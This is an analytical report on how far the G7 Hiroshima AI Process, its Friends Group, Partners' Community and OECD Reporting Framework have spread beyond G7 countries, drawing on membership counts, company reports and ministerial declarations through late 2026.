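Roughly seven in ten members attended the Tokyo meeting in 2025, and about half attended in 2026. Even allowing for the 2025 figure being approximate, fewer governments came to the second meeting than to the first, although the group had gained eleven members. MIC has not said why. Two meetings are limited evidence, and a government that skips a trip to Tokyo may still join the exchanges of information that MIC says take place regularly. But 32 of the 66 members sent nobody to the group's main event of 2026, so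 the number of members is a poor measure of how many governments are active.

Joining the Friends Group does not give a country a place in the G7's own discussions. When G7 digital ministers discussed the security of the most capable AI models in October 2026, only G7 members and the OECD took part, 春夏冬 reported. The Friends Group members Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the meeting only for a separate item on protecting young people online, as did Brazil, which is not a member. Japan's minister nevertheless told the meeting that Japan would use the Friends Group to share G7 values globally.

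### The Partners' Community

Companies and other organisations cannot join the Friends Group, but since February 2025 they have been able to join the Partners' Community. MIC set up the community to help the group's member governments understand and apply the process, and to encourage more AI developers to use the Reporting Framework. The community has grown faster than the group, from 16 founding organisations to 26 in October 2025, 38 in March 2026 and 52 in October 2026.

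Twelve of the 16 founders were companies, seven of them Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and five American (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). The others were the OECD, the World Bank, JICA and the non-profit SaferAI.

The mix had broadened somewhat by February 2026, when there were 36 partners:

- **Companies (25).** Ten were American and nine Japanese, and two more were the Japanese arms of the US firms Box and Oracle. Only four came from elsewhere: Data Privacy and AI (Germany), EY (United Kingdom), Infosys (India) and Impact AI (South Africa).
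- **International and public bodies (5).** The UN Development Programme and the World Economic Forum had joined the OECD, the World Bank and JICA.
- **Trade and professional associations (2).** These were the Business Software Alliance and ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists.
- **Non-profits, research and education (4).** These were CAIDP, SaferAI, the Canadian AI research institute Mila, and Fayston Preparatory School.

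More than half of the partners were thus American or Japanese companies, and none was a Chinese company. The community adds less geographical breadth than the Friends Group, but it includes several of the companies that build the most advanced models, which most member governments could not bring in by joining. In October 2026, the community also gained Partnership on AI, a US non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, and the Japanese firm AI Assurance.

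A company can become a partner whether or not its government has joined the Friends Group. For example, the South African company Impact AI became a partner in 2025, while South Africa's government was outside the group. Being a partner is also separate from reporting on how a company applies the Code of Conduct. In November 2025, MIC listed Adobe as a partner but not among the organisations with published reports, while the Canadian telecoms company TELUS had published a report without being a partner.

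## What has the framework changed outside the G7?

The Framework has changed fairly little outside the G7 so far. Seven organisations based outside the G7 countries have published reports on how they apply the Code of Conduct, and Japan and its partners have run several workshops and courses. There is no well-documented case of a law outside the G7 that cites the Guiding Principles or the Code of Conduct. Most members of the Friends Group have no say when G7 ministers discuss the most capable AI models.

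### How the Reporting Framework works

Company reports are the easiest evidence to count, because the OECD publishes them all in full. The Reporting Framework had 39 questions in its first version, according to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two US research organisations. The questions fell into seven sections:

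1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and securing information
3. transparency about advanced AI systems
4. organisational governance and incident management
5. content authentication
6. research on AI safety
7. human and global interests.

There was no page limit, and each organisation decided whether to describe a particular model, its practices as a whole, or both.

An organisation must declare that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff then check that the organisation is in an eligible country (one that belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or adheres to the OECD AI Principles), that every question has been answered and that the links work. They do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD also warns readers of the published reports that taking part does not certify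 compliance with the Code of Conduct.

The OECD can remove an organisation from its list of recognised participants, for instance if the organisation goes more than a year without reporting or acts in a way that contradicts its report. But the OECD does not examine the substance of the reports, so someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee, would probably have to find the contradiction.

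### From the 2024 pilot to version 2.0

Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft of the Reporting Framework between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot*. Five of those countries (Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland) were outside the G7. The framework opened in February 2025, with a first deadline in mid-April.

Nineteen organisations answered in that first round, though sources give different figures. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists 20 participants, but Rakuten appears twice. CAIDP gives 17 because its list omits MGOIT (a tiny Romanian firm) and West Lake (a US research and education service). TELUS Digital became the twentieth reporter in May, in time for the OECD's analysis, and five more organisations followed by the end of 2025, so figures of 20 and 25 also circulate.

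In March 2026 the OECD was piloting a revised version with organisations from seven countries. It launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May, the day before G7 ministers met there (OECD, 2026). The new version has a simpler form, covers newer technology such as AI agents, and distinguishes between model developers, application builders and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. The aim was to attract smaller firms. Bogen and colleagues had recommended similar changes in January, though the OECD had probably begun the revision by then. Takemi describes the sequence of reports, analysis and revision as a "learning loop".

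More than 50 organisations had pledged to report under version 2.0 when it launched. By 2 October, 31 organisations had published reports, including seven from Japan, and the total reached 35 on 19 November. These 35 included fewer than half of the organisations that had pledged. Amazon, SoftBank and the French model developer Mistral AI had pledged but not yet published.

| Country in the OECD's list | First version, 2025 | Version 2.0, to 19 November 2026 |
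|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Italy and United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
| All other countries | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** |

All of the growth came from two G7 countries, France and Canada. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch, so French companies may have heard more about the questionnaire. The share of reporters from outside the G7 fell from one in five to one in seven.

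Renewal has also been patchy. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that used the first version had reported again by 19 November. The other nine organisations' reports were all more than a year old by the end of that month, although the OECD's rules for the pilot required a new one every twelve months.

### Who reports from outside the G7

Across both versions, seven of the 44 organisations that have reported come from outside the seven G7 countries:

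| Organisation | Country | First version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai21 | Israel | Yes | No |
| Milestone | Denmark | Yes | No |
| MGOIT | Romania | Yes | Yes |
| Fayston Preparatory School | South Korea | Yes | Yes |
| Infosys | India | Yes | Yes |
| Criteo | Luxembourg | No | Yes |
| By My Side Labs | South Korea | No | Yes |

Denmark, Luxembourg and Romania are in the EU, which takes part in the G7. Excluding reporters from these three countries leaves four. Israel and South Korea belong to the OECD, so Infosys, an IT services company, is the only reporter from a country outside both the OECD and the EU. More than a third of the countries in the Friends Group are outside both.

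These organisations are also very different from the developers of the most advanced systems, for whom the G7 wrote its code. One is a school, and Bogen and colleagues classify MGOIT as having fewer than ten employees. Only ai21 is known mainly for developing large language models, and it has not reported under version 2.0.

The eligibility rule explains part of the shortfall. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries whose organisations had no official way to report that they followed the Code of Conduct, even though their governments had joined the Friends Group. The researchers were unsure about three of these countries (Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus), since the EU's own adherence to the OECD AI Principles might be enough. The other ten were Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam.

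Bogen and colleagues recommended opening the questionnaire to organisations from every Friends Group country, but the pilot of version 2.0 still restricted eligibility by jurisdiction. This restriction can't be the only obstacle, because organisations in Argentina, Egypt, Serbia and Singapore were eligible and none has reported. Low awareness may be another. About half of the 110 respondents to Bogen and colleagues' survey had heard of the Reporting Framework but did not know it in detail. Awareness among companies in general is probably lower, because the researchers recruited respondents partly through LinkedIn and professional mailing lists.

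Experience in India suggests that direct contact may help. Infosys, a member of the Partners' Community, published its first report in December 2025. Two months later it co-hosted an event in New Delhi with the OECD and MIC, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). But no other Indian company had reported by November.

### What the first reports contained

The OECD's analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered 20 reports. In its summary, the OECD (2025) said that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing (red-teaming) and AI tools that help developers understand how a model behaves. It concluded that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, but it relied on the companies' own descriptions, which nobody had checked.

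According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, participants also told the OECD that writing a report had helped them internally, for example with coordination. This is plausible, since whoever fills in the form has to ask the security, legal and research teams what they do. Some companies were unsure whether to describe the whole organisation or a particular system.

Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports and were more critical. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one wrote mainly about particular models. The reports were 9 to 60 pages long, and about a third of them relied heavily on links to other documents. Most did not clearly separate what a company already did from what it planned to do. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores. TELUS Digital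 marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

A customer comparing two developers' reports would learn something about how each one organises its safety work, but not which one does it better. The reports are also weak evidence that the Code of Conduct changed anyone's behaviour, because a company with a mature safety team could fill in the questionnaire by describing what it was doing before 2023. Bogen and colleagues asked reporting organisations whether the exercise had encouraged changes in internal policy, but gave no count of the answers. An earlier University of Tokyo study, which they summarise, interviewed 11 reporting organisations, mostly Japanese companies and four US ones, so it adds little about motives in other countries.

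### Has any country written the texts into its own rules?

A government could adopt the Guiding Principles or the Code of Conduct as national policy even if none of its companies reported. The best evidence of adoption would be a law, guideline or procurement rule that cites one of them. Similar wording would not be enough, because it could come from the OECD AI Principles, which both texts build on and many governments had already accepted.

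Very little evidence of this kind has emerged outside the G7. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs states that implementation is expanding to the Global South, but it does not name any law or guideline there that uses either text, though Japan would have good reason to publicise one. A regulator may have cited the Code of Conduct in a document that attracted no attention abroad, or officials may have borrowed from it without saying so.

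The closest thing to policy uptake is Singapore's plan to compare the Code of Conduct with ASEAN's expanded AI guide. According to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, Japan's MIC would co-lead the work under an ASEAN working group on AI governance that Singapore chairs. A company in Malaysia, for example, could use the comparison to see which parts of the Code of Conduct it already meets by following the ASEAN guide. The comparison would not oblige any government to change its rules, and there is no sign yet that Singapore or Japan has published it.

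### Workshops and training

Japan and its partners have delivered more in training than in policy, although several of the larger projects were still plans when the Friends Group announced them in March 2026.

| Activity | Status |
|---|---|
| Online AI course for the Global South, run by Japan's aid agency JICA | Delivered in 2025; expansion planned for 2026 |
| OECD AI Policy Toolkit workshop in Thailand | Delivered on 6 August 2025 |
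| Event on the Reporting Framework in New Delhi | Delivered on 17 February 2026 |
| AI×Trust, a visit to Japan for officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries | Delivered on 14–20 March 2026 |
| Second toolkit workshop, with Thailand's foreign ministry as a co-host | Planned; no clear record of completion |
| World Bank AI Academy courses for Friends Group members | Announced in March 2026; no clear record of a completed course |

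The activities that took place are only loosely connected to the Framework. The OECD is writing its toolkit to help emerging economies make AI policy based on the OECD AI Principles, so it might well have held the Thai workshop without the Hiroshima AI Process. The second workshop is more closely connected, because the organisers want to use Southeast Asian comments to align the toolkit with the Hiroshima AI Process as well. JICA's course was about building AI capacity. The AI Academy is also mainly about capacity, and its planned subjects include infrastructure, small AI models and applications in local languages.

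Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it wants to promote Japanese AI businesses abroad as well as AI governance, and the AI×Trust programme served both aims. Brazil was included even though it is not in the Friends Group, so a country does not have to join to receive this kind of help.

Japan has not published any follow-up showing what participants did with what they learned, so for now there is evidence that the training took place but not that it changed anything. The training may still prove useful. An official who has spent a week discussing risk assessment may write a better guideline two years later, and it would be unreasonable to expect a law within months of a workshop.

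### The Friends Group in the G7's decisions

G7 ministers have continued to endorse the process without giving the Friends Group a role in their decisions. According to the G7 (2025) declaration, South Korea was the only guest country at their December 2025 meeting in Montréal. The ministers recognised that the Reporting Framework helps build users' trust and noted "the interest in its continued uptake". MIC's *Results of the G7 Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2025) says that a toolkit to help smaller companies adopt AI also drew on the outcomes of the Hiroshima AI Process.

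The declaration of 29 May 2026 has one sentence on the Friends Group, in which the G7 (2026) ministers welcomed the initiatives of the group and the Partners' Community, the arrival of more developing countries, and the Action Plan. They did not ask the group to do anything or promise to consult it. They gave stronger praise to the revised Reporting Framework, calling it "a key multi-stakeholder platform" for bringing approaches to AI risk closer together. MIC's summary, *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), goes slightly further than the declaration by applying this praise to the Hiroshima AI Process as a whole.

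The ministers also planned new discussions on making AI risk assessments easier to compare. They named the OECD, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and unspecified stakeholders as participants. They did not name the Friends Group, which would have been a natural participant because comparing risk assessments is close to the purpose of the Reporting Framework.

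Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and Switzerland attended the May meeting as guests from outside the G7. All except Brazil belonged to the Friends Group. The guests could take part in the discussions, but the declaration came only from the G7 ministers.

The ministers met again online on 20 October, and guests joined only the session on protecting minors. France proposed at that session an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks young people face, according to 春夏冬, whose account draws on MIC's summary and its provisional translation of the chair's statement.

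The session without guests, on frontier AI (the most capable models), dealt with the risks that the Code of Conduct asks developers to test for. The chair's statement covered cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. Ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release. They also saw a need for G7 members to coordinate how they share information about risks and incidents, and considered setting up a high-level group to do this.

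It is reasonable to keep such a meeting small, since most of the leading developers are in G7 countries and governments may be reluctant to discuss security weaknesses in front of a large group. But France, as chair, described the risks of frontier models as inherently global because the models cross borders. A serious failure could affect not only Canada but also Kenya or Indonesia, which were not represented in that session.

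The statement lists the Hiroshima AI Process's Reporting Framework among the existing efforts that G7 members could use in future work, alongside the OECD, standards bodies and the measurement network. As 春夏冬 reports it, the list does not include the Friends Group. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had also talked to international counterparts in September about setting up an organisation to tackle AI safety. If G7 governments create a new body, its membership rules will matter more to countries outside the G7 than another statement of welcome in a declaration.

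### An incremental step or a common foundation?

In GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the “dark side” of AI*, published around the launch of the Friends Group in May 2024, David Boling, an analyst at the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, called the process a rather incremental attempt at global regulation. Boling said Japan wanted to influence how other countries regulate AI but would "nudge countries, not judge countries", and thought the process would struggle to produce anything beyond high-level principles of limited value.

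Japan's communications minister claimed at the October 2026 meeting that the process already functions as a common foundation for AI governance in the international community.

Boling underestimated what the process would produce. Public reports from 44 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, are more than a statement of principles, even if nobody verifies them. But Boling was right about the method. Neither Japan nor the OECD assesses member governments, and it is hard to find a country outside the G7 that has changed its rules because of the nudging.

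Japan's claim is much easier to defend within the G7, where the chair's statement in October started from the Hiroshima AI Process and the May declaration. To defend it for the wider international community, Japan would need examples of governments building on the texts themselves. A good first example would be a published comparison of the texts with the ASEAN guide that a Southeast Asian regulator then used.
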